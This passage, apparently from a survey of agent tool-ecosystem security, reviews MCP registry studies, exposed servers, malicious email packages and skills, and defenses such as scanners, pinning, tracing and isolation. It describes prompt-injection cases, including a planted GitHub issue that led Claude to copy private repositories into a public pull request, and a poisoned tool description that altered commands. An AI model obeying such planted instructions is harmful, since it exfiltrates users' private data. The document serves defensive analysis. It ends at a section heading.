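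Lin and colleagues suggest using a finished graph to detect attacks, since a call that follows no known arrow could be a sign of prompt injection. But in an agent that loads tools freely, the first call to any new tool would also follow no known arrow. The host would have to update the graph before that call, or it would flag ordinary work as a possible attack.

Taint tracking depends less on a finished graph because it follows the calls the agent actually makes. If the host has marked the designer's card number, it can look for that mark in the arguments of a newly loaded tool. The host must still determine whether the tool sends data to an outside party, and it can detect the problem only after the model has written the call. A host could use the mark to block that call, but AgentRaft only records it for the panel to judge.

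## Field observation: tool registries, exposed servers and incidents

Checking a tool is useful only if the agent later calls the same tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, tested this on an August 2026 snapshot of all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry. For the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, Kraishan compared successive versions of the server's description, the packages that contain its program and the addresses of any remote endpoints.

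### Does a reviewed server stay the same?

| What changed between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything on record | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Something, silently | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| The description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| The host of a remote endpoint | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the server keeps its identifiers while its description or destination changes. The other 12,743 servers in the registry had only one version, so they couldn't show a change. Of all servers in the registry, 21 percent changed something and 1.7 percent moved to another host under the same name.

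Most silent changes were new descriptions. Kraishan counts every new description, so correcting a spelling mistake probably counts as much as stating a new purpose. These descriptions cover the server as a whole, but the model relies on the definitions of individual tools. The registry doesn't store those definitions in any of its 72,606 version records.

The 40.6 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often tools change their behaviour. It includes harmless edits and omits the changes a reviewer would most want to know about. The operator of the designer's invoice formatter could add a free-text field to the tool's schema, or start keeping a copy of every invoice, without changing anything in the registry.

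Kraishan expects most of the 370 redirections to be routine migrations. But the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify installed clients of the move. A host that saved the old address at installation will keep using it, but one that looks up the name each time it loads the server, as a host that loads tools at run time might, will send the designer's data to the new address without anyone approving the change.

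Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. This conclusion is too strong, because many users install a server long after its first release, and some early changes may be developers correcting their first upload.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Among servers with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. This is a correlation, and Kraishan favors the explanation that careless development causes both. Program size may also contribute, and the comparison doesn't adjust for it. Kraishan found that larger programs produce more findings, and larger projects may also revise their descriptions more often.

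A finding here is only a match with a suspicious pattern in the code. Kraishan checked 294 of them by hand and judged 165 (56 percent) to be real. Nobody else labelled the sample, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have agreed. A server's popularity, measured by GitHub stars, had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

### How many servers forward tokens?

Kraishan also searched the published code for token passthrough, which the Model Context Protocol forbids. The scanner flagged 98 of the 14,353 servers (0.68 percent). In the labelled sample, 33 of 42 such findings were real, which lowers the estimate to 0.54 percent, or about 77 servers.

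That correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for cases the scanner missed. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had passed as clean and found token forwarding in two of them (1.7 percent). Two cases are too few for a new estimate, but with an average of 19 files from each repository, the true rate could be several times 0.54 percent if those 120 files were at all typical. Kraishan rightly describes the corrected rates as lower bounds.

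Kraishan's findings are also less certain for remote servers, because they are based on code that developers published on GitHub, and a server's operator can run different code.

### Scanning the open internet

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers instead. For each of four scans in July 2026, Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including server directories, code hosts and public records of web certificates. The last scan had 4,110 candidate addresses. A program sent each address an opening MCP message and accepted it as a server if it gave a valid reply. The four scans confirmed 640 different servers. A second program tested 414 of them by reading their tool lists and calling tools with inputs designed to reveal weaknesses.

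Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8 percent) had no OAuth login. A server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or a key, so this isn't the rate of "unauthenticated servers", although Padilla calls it that at one point. A better figure comes from the third scan, in which 106 of 464 servers (23 percent) let callers use tools without any credential.

The way Padilla selected servers also raises the first percentage. If a server refused the opening message because the message had no token, Padilla's program treated the server as unconfirmed and did not test it. Servers that rejected the later test messages dropped out as well. Many servers with a proper login may therefore be missing from the sample. Padilla does cite a larger study by Zhou and colleagues, which also found that most of its 7,973 servers lacked OAuth.

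An open server mainly endangers its operator. Padilla counted 687 tools that needed no credential and whose names or descriptions suggested that they run commands, so a stranger might be able to run commands on the operator's machine. The agent's user is also at risk if the server stores anything for her, such as a half-finished transfer.

Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6 percent) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived test deployments, restarts on hosting platforms and developers' laptops going offline. A server that was briefly unavailable would count as gone, so the figure overstates how many closed for good. Padilla also treats the turnover as a sign that developers skip security reviews, which the scans can't show. The turnover makes reviewing servers by address less useful, since a server may be gone within days and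 the same code may reappear at another address.

Padilla manually confirmed 68 vulnerabilities in the tested servers and reported them to the developers. In one case, a tool for fetching web pages could reach the internal service that provides the operator's cloud credentials. Padilla confirmed this from the delay in the server's response and did not collect any credentials.

### Poisoned descriptions: none, or one server in nine?

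Researchers who looked for tool poisoning, meaning hidden orders in a tool's name or description, in public servers got very different results.

| Study | Where it looked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Source code of servers in the official registry | Wording that matches four patterns of hidden orders | 0 of 14,353 servers |
| Li and Gao | Tools from four unofficial registries | Suspicious wording, including mentions of other tools | 18 servers |
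| Hasan and colleagues | Open-source servers | Alerts from a scanner made for MCP | 5.5% |
| Padilla | Live servers on the internet | Suspicious wording, plus reactions to test messages | 47 of 414 servers (11.4%) |

Kraishan's scanner detected no poisoned tool definitions, but it extracted definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it could not have detected any in the rest. Kraishan gives a statistical upper limit of 0.027 percent for the share of servers with poisoned definitions. For zero detections among n servers, that limit is z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96. Using 4,238 for n raises it to about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,100. Even this higher limit applies only to wording that the scanner's four patterns would catch. With no detections to label, Kraishan also could not measure how accurate those patterns are.

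In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) extracted 31,058 tools and flagged 18 servers. In at least five cases, the developer seems to have mentioned another tool in the description without malicious intent. For example, the description of one tool that lists emails includes an instruction to use a second tool to mark an email as handled. Whether a detector flags this as an attempt to steer the model depends on how broad the detector is.

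The 5.5 percent figure comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025), a study of 1,899 open-source servers that also found ordinary software vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent of them. If 5.5 percent of Kraishan's 4,238 repositories had contained poisoning that the patterns could recognise, the scanner should have found about 230 cases. The gap is too large to be chance, so the detectors must have counted different things, unless the servers were very different.

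Padilla's category is the broadest. Besides searching descriptions for suspicious phrases, the program sent servers a made-up tool definition and checked whether it appeared in a later response, so a server that merely repeats its input might be flagged. It also requested each tool list twice, 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and looked for changes the server hadn't announced. Registry records can't show such changes, but Padilla doesn't report how many of the 47 servers failed that test. Padilla also hasn't measured how often the program is wrong.

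Blatant poisoning therefore seems to be rare in the official registry, and the higher figures don't establish that many servers are hostile. None of these studies measured subtle poisoning. The helpful-looking tools that hijacked agents in the Chord experiments didn't need hidden instructions, so a search for suspicious wording would probably miss them.

### An email package that turned hostile

A census can estimate how many servers have a weakness, but not how many people have lost anything because of it. Evidence of losses comes from individual cases, which can show that a theft happened or could happen without establishing how common such thefts are.

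Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published the package postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The package copied Postmark's real MCP server and worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Koi, a security company whose software flagged the change, published the first report.

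The tool's visible purpose stayed the same. The model passed the email to a tool that needed it, and the program then added another recipient without the model's involvement. A prompt showing the model's arguments would not have shown the added recipient. Kraishan's method would also have missed such a change in a registered server, because one new line of code doesn't alter a description, a package name or an address.

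According to Koi, users had come to trust the package over months. But The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 benign versions appeared within about two days. The package also impersonated Postmark from the beginning, since Postmark had never published its server on npm. The case is a real example of a silent change, but the tool did not have a long good record.

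The amount of harm is unknown. Koi estimated that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20 percent were in active use, treated each of those 300 as an organisation and guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count is an observation, and The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the new version sent email data out, but doesn't give a number of victims.

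Schneider's point that a local server changes only when the user installs an update doesn't hold for the many users who set their client to run the latest version of a package. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports an analysis by the security company Noma, which notes that such a client fetches any new version each time the agent loads the server. A user with that setting could have received the hostile version the next time the server started, without doing anything. This risk comes from loading at run time, even though the user chose the package in advance.

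### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak through a server that nobody had tampered with. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can open an issue, normally a bug report or a request, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with every repository its user's credentials allow.

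The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. They asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted instructions, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the fictional user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

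The researchers demonstrated the leak on their own account, and Invariant Labs reports no real victims. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so the leak depended on a user who had switched to automatic approval or didn't read the prompts. The researchers think many users do this but give no figures.

The case is still important because a single server met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, so counting combinations of separate servers would have missed this pathway. According to Help Net Security, Noma found all three conditions in half of the servers that can communicate with the outside, but this figure doesn't show that anyone exploited them.

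Invariant Labs calls the problem a critical vulnerability but also explains that the server's code has no bug. GitHub can't fix it with a patch because the server is supposed to read issues and propose changes.

### Anthropic's Git server beside a file-system server

In the third case the code did have bugs. Git is the program that developers use to record versions of their files, and Anthropic maintained an official MCP server for it. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three flaws:

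- A user could configure the server to work in one repository, but the server never checked requests against that setting. It would open any repository on the machine that it had access to.
- The tool for creating a new repository accepted any folder, including one that held login keys. Other tools could then read the files in it into the context.
- The tool for comparing versions passed part of its input to Git without checking it, so a crafted request could overwrite a file.

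An attacker without access to the machine could use text in a web page or a project's documentation to lead the model to make the requests. By themselves, the flaws allowed an attacker to destroy files or bring private ones into the model's context, though Cyata notes that they gave no direct way to send those files out.

The result was worse if the agent could also write files, either through Anthropic's file-system server or the editor it ran in. Git can run commands specified in a repository's settings. The attacker's text could make the model create a repository with the Git server, write its settings with the file-system server, and then call an ordinary Git function that ran the attacker's command. This didn't require a flaw in the file-system server, so someone reviewing that server alone would have had no reason to object to it. A reviewer who looked only at the Git server could have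 missed the most serious consequence of its bugs.

Cyata first reported two of the problems in June 2025, and Anthropic's bug-reporting programme initially classed the report as informative, not as a vulnerability. In July, the researchers also reported the comparison flaw and the way to run commands. Anthropic accepted the report in September. Developers removed the tool for creating repositories in version 2025.9.25, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the remaining fixes came in version 2025.12.18. Cyata describes what an attacker could have done during those months but names no victims.

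### Malicious skills

Since early 2026, most reports of hostile components have concerned skills. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that an audit by Koi found 341 of 2,857 skills (12 percent) to be malicious. To publish a skill, a person needed only a GitHub account at least a week old.

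In 335 of the 341, the instructions claimed that the user had to install another program first. On Macs, that program was ordinary malware that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It collected files directly from the computer, so the model didn't have to pass data from one tool to another.

Later counts range widely:

| Source | Malicious skills | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
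| Koi's first audit | 341 | ClawHub at the start of February 2026 |
| Koi's later update | 824 | A larger ClawHub |
| Antiy CERT | At least 1,184 | Skills from twelve publisher accounts |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats* | 76 | Cases that researchers confirmed by hand, with copies counted separately |
| *MalSkillBench* | 703 | Samples from public ClawHub repositories |

Koi's later figure appears in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). Antiy's appears in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which adds that a single account published 677 of the 1,184. One person with a script can therefore greatly change the percentage of malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) has the lowest number because its researchers didn't have time to check every skill their scanner flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 86 percent of its samples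 and attributes the lack of variety to a few large campaigns.

These figures don't measure the chance that a user installs a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people choose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that attackers tried to influence that choice by imitating the names of popular skills and inflating download counts and ratings so that theirs would appear first. An agent that searches a marketplace itself could be misled in the same way if its search uses those rankings.

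Noma considers skills less prone to silent change than MCP servers, since a skill is usually a set of files that stays the same until somebody updates it. But attackers can still change a skill after people install it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers on another marketplace, skills.sh, copied existing skills, published them under similar names, waited for people to install them, and then added instructions for the agent to collect passwords and keys and send them out. Vercel, which runs the marketplace, and Microsoft removed the skills that the security company Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete their own copies.

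One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure counts installations, not people, and may include copies installed before the attackers added the harmful instructions. Zenity couldn't say how many people lost data.

### A breach with a count of victims

The clearest harm to users comes from an honest company's server. Mittwald, a German web host, offered an MCP server that let customers' assistants manage their websites. According to the company's incident report, as summarised in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who used it and compromised 56 customer projects. These tokens prove that a user has already logged in, so the attacker didn't need a password.

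Nothing in David's summary suggests that the attacker had to deceive a customer's model. The customers had connected a legitimate server from a company they already trusted with their websites, and the server itself leaked their credentials. The breach shows that a server can expose its users' tokens even if its tools are not malicious and its descriptions are accurate. The same breach could have happened with only one tool and no loading at run time.

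*Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported on hostile servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they started one program that stole data and another that tampered with the clipboard before the agent made its first tool call, so a prompt before each call would have come too late. The same would be true if an agent found and launched such a server during a task, but none of the incidents described here is known to have begun that way.

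## Ways to reveal flows: scanners, traces and approval prompts

A tool that an agent loads during a task can be checked at several points. A scanner can examine the server before the model reads its tools, and the host can compare a tool's definition with the previous version. An approval prompt shows the user a call before it is sent, and a trace records the call for later review. Like the reviews described earlier, most of these checks examine one component at a time.

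### Scanning one tool or the whole installation

According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan*, the scanner searches the user's configuration files for servers, connects to them and retrieves their tool descriptions. It checks these partly on the user's machine and partly by sending them to the company's own models. The security company Snyk acquired Invariant Labs in 2025 and now offers a successor, Agent Scan, which also covers skills.

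The scanner has to start a local server to read its descriptions, so hostile startup code can run before the scan finishes. Snyk's Agent Scan displays each command and prompts the user for consent before running it, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox.

In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) added a preview of toxic flow analysis, which considers all the installed tools together. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way out. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps:

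1. The program builds a graph of the orders in which the agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by its level of trust, the sensitivity of its data and whether it could send data out.
2. It searches the graph for sequences that would break security if the agent carried them out, and gives each one a score.

These labels roughly match the earlier categories of intake tools, private readers and senders. They apply to individual tools rather than whole servers, so the analysis can find a flow inside a single server. Invariant Labs reports that it found the GitHub leak by running its analyser on GitHub's server.

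The designer's assistant met all three of Willison's conditions before it loaded the invoice formatter, so it would probably trigger a warning from the start, as would many useful agents. A warning that is always on can't help the designer decide whether to use the formatter. A more useful check would compare the graph before and after loading and show her only the new routes, such as one from her accounts to the formatter's operator.

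Agent Scan runs when the user starts it or at regular intervals in the background, so a tool loaded between scans doesn't appear in the results until the next scan. According to Snyk Labs, toxic flow analysis can also use data from running agents. MCP-Scan has a proxy mode for this, which monitors live sessions.

### How accurate are the scanners?

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports an independent test of two scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. MCP-Scan caught four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The total is low partly because MCP-Scan has a narrow purpose and doesn't examine the code, settings or results where most of the attacks were. But it also missed at least six of the ten servers built around poisoned tool definitions. The test counted detections server by server, so it did not measure how well toxic flow analysis finds routes between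 servers.

The other scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to inspect the code and configuration. It was good at finding malicious code and launch commands but weak on subtly misleading text, which a hostile tool needs to get chosen for a task. In *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), its developers report much better results for its skill scanner, with an F1 score above 0.98 for the strongest models on a benchmark they built themselves. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect. That score is for skills, not servers, so it doesn't contradict the weaker result and can't be assumed to apply to servers.

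Code scanners are least accurate on the findings that matter most for pathways. When Kraishan checked findings by hand, 93 percent of those about software dependencies without a fixed version were real, compared with 17 percent of those about command injection. A scanner can recognise a dependency without a fixed version from one line. The danger of command injection depends on whether an outside value later reaches a command, and matching the line that runs the command doesn't establish where the value came from.

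A scanner may also be unable to read the code. In a small test by its developers, the static analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) detected both vulnerable Python servers but none of the seven vulnerable JavaScript ones. Running the servers in a sandbox identified all nine.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines both approaches by tracing flows through a server's code and then having an agent try to exploit them. Its developers report no false alarms on their set of benign servers. Ananto and colleagues, who have a competing program, ran VIPER-MCP on their own set of servers, where it flagged 48 and confirmed exploits in 11. The other 37 were not necessarily false alarms, because in one case the agent tested a tool with an ordinary public web address, which could not have revealed the weakness.

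For skills, several scanners have examined the same items, and they rarely agree:

- *ClawHub Security Signals* compares three scanners on 67,453 skills. A single scanner accounted for 81.9 percent of the flagged skills, and all three flagged only 0.69 percent of skills.
- *Context Matters* (2026) compares five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace. All five flagged the same 33 skills, while 1,629 skills were flagged by exactly two.

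Because scanners disagree, a marketplace's "passed" label depends heavily on which scanner it uses. Some scanners look for malware in bundled files and others for suspicious instructions, so each may be catching a different problem, and their disagreement doesn't show which is right.

Neither Invariant Labs nor Snyk Labs gave an accuracy figure when they announced toxic flow analysis. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a recent comparison of skill scanners, leaves out Agent Scan because that tool focuses on prompt injection and vulnerabilities. The GitHub case shows that flow analysis can find a real pathway, but not how many pathways it misses or how many of its warnings are useful.

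### Pinning a definition

A host can detect some silent changes by pinning, which means storing a hash of each tool's definition when the user approves the tool. A hash is a short code computed from the definition's text, and changing even one letter almost certainly changes the code. Each time the host fetches the definition again, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the host can withhold the tool and show the user the old and new versions.

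pratikdhanave (2025), in *MCP-Scan*, describes using the scanner this way, with a baseline hash for every description and an alert at the next scan if one has changed. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, a post by a security company, recommends alerting users whenever a tool appears or its description changes. The host has to keep its own record because the official registry doesn't store tool definitions.

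Suppose the designer approved the formatter on Monday and the host stored a hash of its definition. On Tuesday, the operator adds a sentence to the description asking for the client's payment history. The hash no longer matches, so the host can stop before the model reads the new sentence. On Wednesday, the operator restores the old description and changes the program to keep a copy of every invoice. The definition matches Monday's, so the host sends the bank details as usual.

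| Change | Does the formatter's hash change? |
|---|---|
| The operator corrects a spelling mistake in the description | Yes |
| The description requests the client's payment history | Yes |
| The schema gains a free-text field | Only if the hash covers the schema |
| The remote program starts keeping copies | No |
| The agent loads a second tool that can send data out | No |

The host can check more of a local server than of a remote one, whose code stays on the operator's computer, where the host can't hash it. With a local server, the host can pin the package's exact version or hash its files, which would have stopped users' machines from automatically fetching the hostile version of postmark-mcp.

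Pinning also produces alarms for harmless edits. Kraishan found that rewritten descriptions were the most common silent change, so a strict host could often prompt users to approve new wording that makes no difference. Users who get used to approving these changes may also approve the sentence about payment history.

A newly loaded tool has no earlier hash to compare against, so the host has to trust the first definition it receives. That is reasonable for a tool the designer will use for a year, but if an agent finds a different formatter for every job, the host has to do this nearly every time.

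Signed tool definitions could help. A publisher signs a definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed since. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or protect the integrity of their content, and they suggest signatures as one remedy. Trail of Bits lists a proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), that would add OAuth signatures to the protocol.

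If a host already had Postmark's key, a signature would let it confirm on first use that a tool advertised as Postmark's came from Postmark. But a signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The formatter's operator could sign Tuesday's description as well as Monday's, and Wednesday's change wouldn't need a new signature.

### What a trace can link

A trace records the steps in one task, including steps that run on different computers. The July revision of MCP describes how to pass trace information between a client and a server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* names three fields for it, which come from the OpenTelemetry standard for monitoring software. The "traceparent" field identifies the trace and the step that made the current request. The "tracestate" field carries extra details for particular monitoring systems, and "baggage" carries labels that applications pass along.

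If the mail server and the formatter both record the trace identifier, an investigator can match their logs to the same task, even though the servers never contacted each other. Without the identifier, the investigator would have to compare timestamps and guess. The fields are a convention, so a server can ignore them, and a hostile server can leave its theft out of its log. Baggage can also expose data, because every server that receives it can read it.

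Suppose the designer's assistant leaves this log:

1. It opens the client's web page, which gives an address for invoices.
2. It reads the designer's hours from a spreadsheet.
3. It calls the formatter, which returns an invoice with the same address in the footer.
4. It emails the invoice to that address.

The log shows the order of the calls and, if the host saved them, their arguments and results. It doesn't show whether the model took the address from the web page or the footer, because both were in the context when it wrote the call. Even if the address had appeared in only one place, the log wouldn't show why the model sent the email. For example, an instruction on the web page might have led it to mail the invoice to an address from the designer's own contacts.

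Provenance records are meant to close this gap by storing where each value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, lists what a record of a tool call should contain: the tool, its schema, the arguments, the result and the later steps that used the result. The survey emphasizes arguments because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source. It cites Agent-Sentry, a system that tracks the sources of values passed to sensitive tools.

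Like AgentRaft's taint tracking, tracing a value to its source becomes difficult when the model paraphrases what it read or acts on it without repeating it. An investigator could instead rerun the step without the web page and see whether the email still goes to the same address. This is close to Goguen and Meseguer's test of deleting one group's commands. But a model can answer differently each time, so one changed result would prove little, and the investigator would need many runs with and without the page.

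A useful trace also contains much of the data it is meant to protect, so the trace needs protecting too. If the host saves every argument and result, for example, the log will hold the designer's bank details. Agent Scan avoids this by not storing the contents or results of tool calls, but then its records can't show what data moved.

New tools are less of a problem for tracing than for pinning. The host can record a new tool's first call like any other, as long as it also records when the tool loaded and which definition the model received. Without the definition, an investigator can see that the assistant called the formatter but not the instructions in the formatter's description about what to send.

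### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt shows one call and, at best, its arguments. To judge the pathway, the user would also need to know where the argument values came from, what text led to the call, and what the receiving tool can do with them.

A poisoned tool description can affect the model before any approval prompt appears. In a test by Trail of Bits, a tool's description included an instruction to add a prefix to every system command, supposedly because the user's operating system required it. The prefix opened the user's home folder to anyone with an account on the machine. Applications including Claude Desktop followed the instruction when they used other tools. Any approval prompt that appeared was for a legitimate command tool, so the user had to notice the added prefix in the command.

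Approval prompts can also be hard to interpret when no attacker is involved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. An uninformative prompt may show the name of a script but not what the script will do to the user's files.

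Permanent approvals hide even more. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent email a product brochure and chooses "Always Allow". In many hosts, that choice covers the mail tool by name, so it also covers later emails with other attachments and recipients. An approval given before the agent loads the formatter stays in force afterwards, even though the formatter's text can then influence what the mail tool sends.

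Their alternative, ConLeash, lets users choose, for example, which folder the attachment may come from and who may receive it. In a 16-person study, participants chose these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose blanket ones in the ordinary design. The researchers tested their own system, and their threat model excludes malicious servers.

### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures, in support of its own product. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless and the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes.

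A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers refused only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

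The testers were not working on their own computers or projects, so some may have been less careful. But the commands were obviously dangerous, while a call that sends bank details to an invoice formatter looks like part of the job, so users might catch it even less often.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much better results with simpler prompts. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

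Prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. There were also only 18 prompts, and the session took about 11 minutes. Either difference, or the tasks themselves, could explain why these participants did better than Anthropic's testers. The study is reasonable evidence for using a few clear prompts, but it can't show that people would stay as careful after months of use.

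Another group in the study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action. Members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions as the actions came up, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a full experiment.

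Developers also seem to have trouble seeing the flows. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants generally understood what they could observe, such as changed files, but were less sure how agents used data out of view. The researchers advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

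Unlike the other methods, a prompt can still draw on what the designer knows. She knows that her accountant needs the payer's name and that the formatter doesn't need her bank password, which no scanner can determine from a description. To make use of that knowledge, the prompt would need to be as specific as "This sends your bank details, from your accounts file, to a tool added two minutes ago." The host could generate that message only if it had kept a provenance record.

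### In time to stop the data

For a tool loaded during a task, the available checks depend on how far the loading has gone:

1. Before a local server starts, the host can show its launch command and scan its package. This is the last chance to catch code that steals files at startup.
2. Before the definition enters the context, the host can scan it, compare its hash and add the tool to a flow graph. A poisoned description has not yet reached the model.
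3. After the model writes a call but before the client sends it, a prompt can show the arguments. If the host tracks provenance, it can also show where they came from.
4. After the client sends the call, a trace can show what left and which tool received it.

A flow graph can reveal a possible pathway before any data moves, while an approval prompt backed by provenance can reveal the actual one. Both need to run quickly enough for a waiting user. pratikdhanave reports that MCP-Scan takes about three seconds on one configuration. *When MCP Servers Attack* reports that AI-Infra-Guard takes about ten minutes and costs about 50 cents per server, which would be acceptable for a directory's review but not while an agent is processing an invoice.

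An ordinary trace is complete only after the flow has happened, but it can still help the designer decide which passwords to change and whom to warn.

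## Architectures that restrict flows, and how they were tested

Adding scanners, traces or prompts does not change the agent's basic architecture, in which one model reads everything and can call every tool. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) attributes the danger to this architecture, because an attacker who gets text into the model's context may gain the use of every tool.

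A different architecture can take away some of that access. It can give each tool its own model, fix the plan before any model reads outside text, label data and check the labels at every call, or limit which calls a task may make.

### A separate model for each tool

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) runs each tool in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request, chooses a tool and passes it the data it needs. The hub uses a model for planning, but ordinary code handles the messages between spokes, and that code doesn't interpret hostile text as instructions.

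If the designer's mail tool needs an invoice laid out, the exchange goes like this:

1. The mail spoke requests a formatting function from the hub.
2. The hub finds a tool that offers one and returns the format for requests and replies. If the user hasn't installed such a tool, the hub can install it with her consent.
3. The mail spoke writes its request, and the hub passes it to the formatter's spoke.
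4. The formatter's spoke replies in the declared format, and the hub passes the reply back.

The user approves the initial request, the message and the reply, unless she has given a lasting permission. The hub's planning model is given the formatter's description. The description can't directly steer the mail tool's model, which is given only a list of available functions. The formatter's operator receives only what the hub forwards.

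Isolation also helps when no one is attacking. In one case study, a user had given a medical app details of her heart surgery and asthma. An ordinary agent later passed them to a flight-booking app that had requested "personal" information. IsolateGPT showed her the data and asked for permission before sharing it. When she refused, the booking app lacked the information to continue, so she would have had to enter the necessary details by hand.

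Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT with GPT-4 on 1,598 attacks. Two thirds came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections in tool results, and the researchers added the rest. An ordinary agent carried out 20.2 percent of the attacks. With IsolateGPT, only 7.6 percent reached a permission request, so even a user who approved everything would have let through at most that share. Every one of those requests carried a warning, which the hub adds when a request doesn't fit its plan for the task. The test counted warnings only during attacks, so it doesn't show how often legitimate requests would trigger them.

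IsolateGPT completed ordinary tasks as often as the unprotected agent. Three quarters of the tasks took less than 30 percent longer, but the two largest, with at least ten tools each, averaged 127 seconds instead of 58. IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. These times don't include waiting for a user to decide, because the test approved every request automatically. The hub can install tools during a task, but the researchers set up the tools for each attack before the attack began.

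The hub is IsolateGPT's weak point because the tools still share its context, even though they no longer share one with each other. In another of Wu and colleagues' case studies, a ride-hailing app tried to add $10 to a competitor's fare, and IsolateGPT prevented it. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack that succeeded by putting the instruction in the app's output. The hub's model read the output when deciding what to do next, then reported an inflated fare for the competitor. In a second attack, an app's description led the planning model to leave out the competitor.

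### A plan made before the model reads anything else

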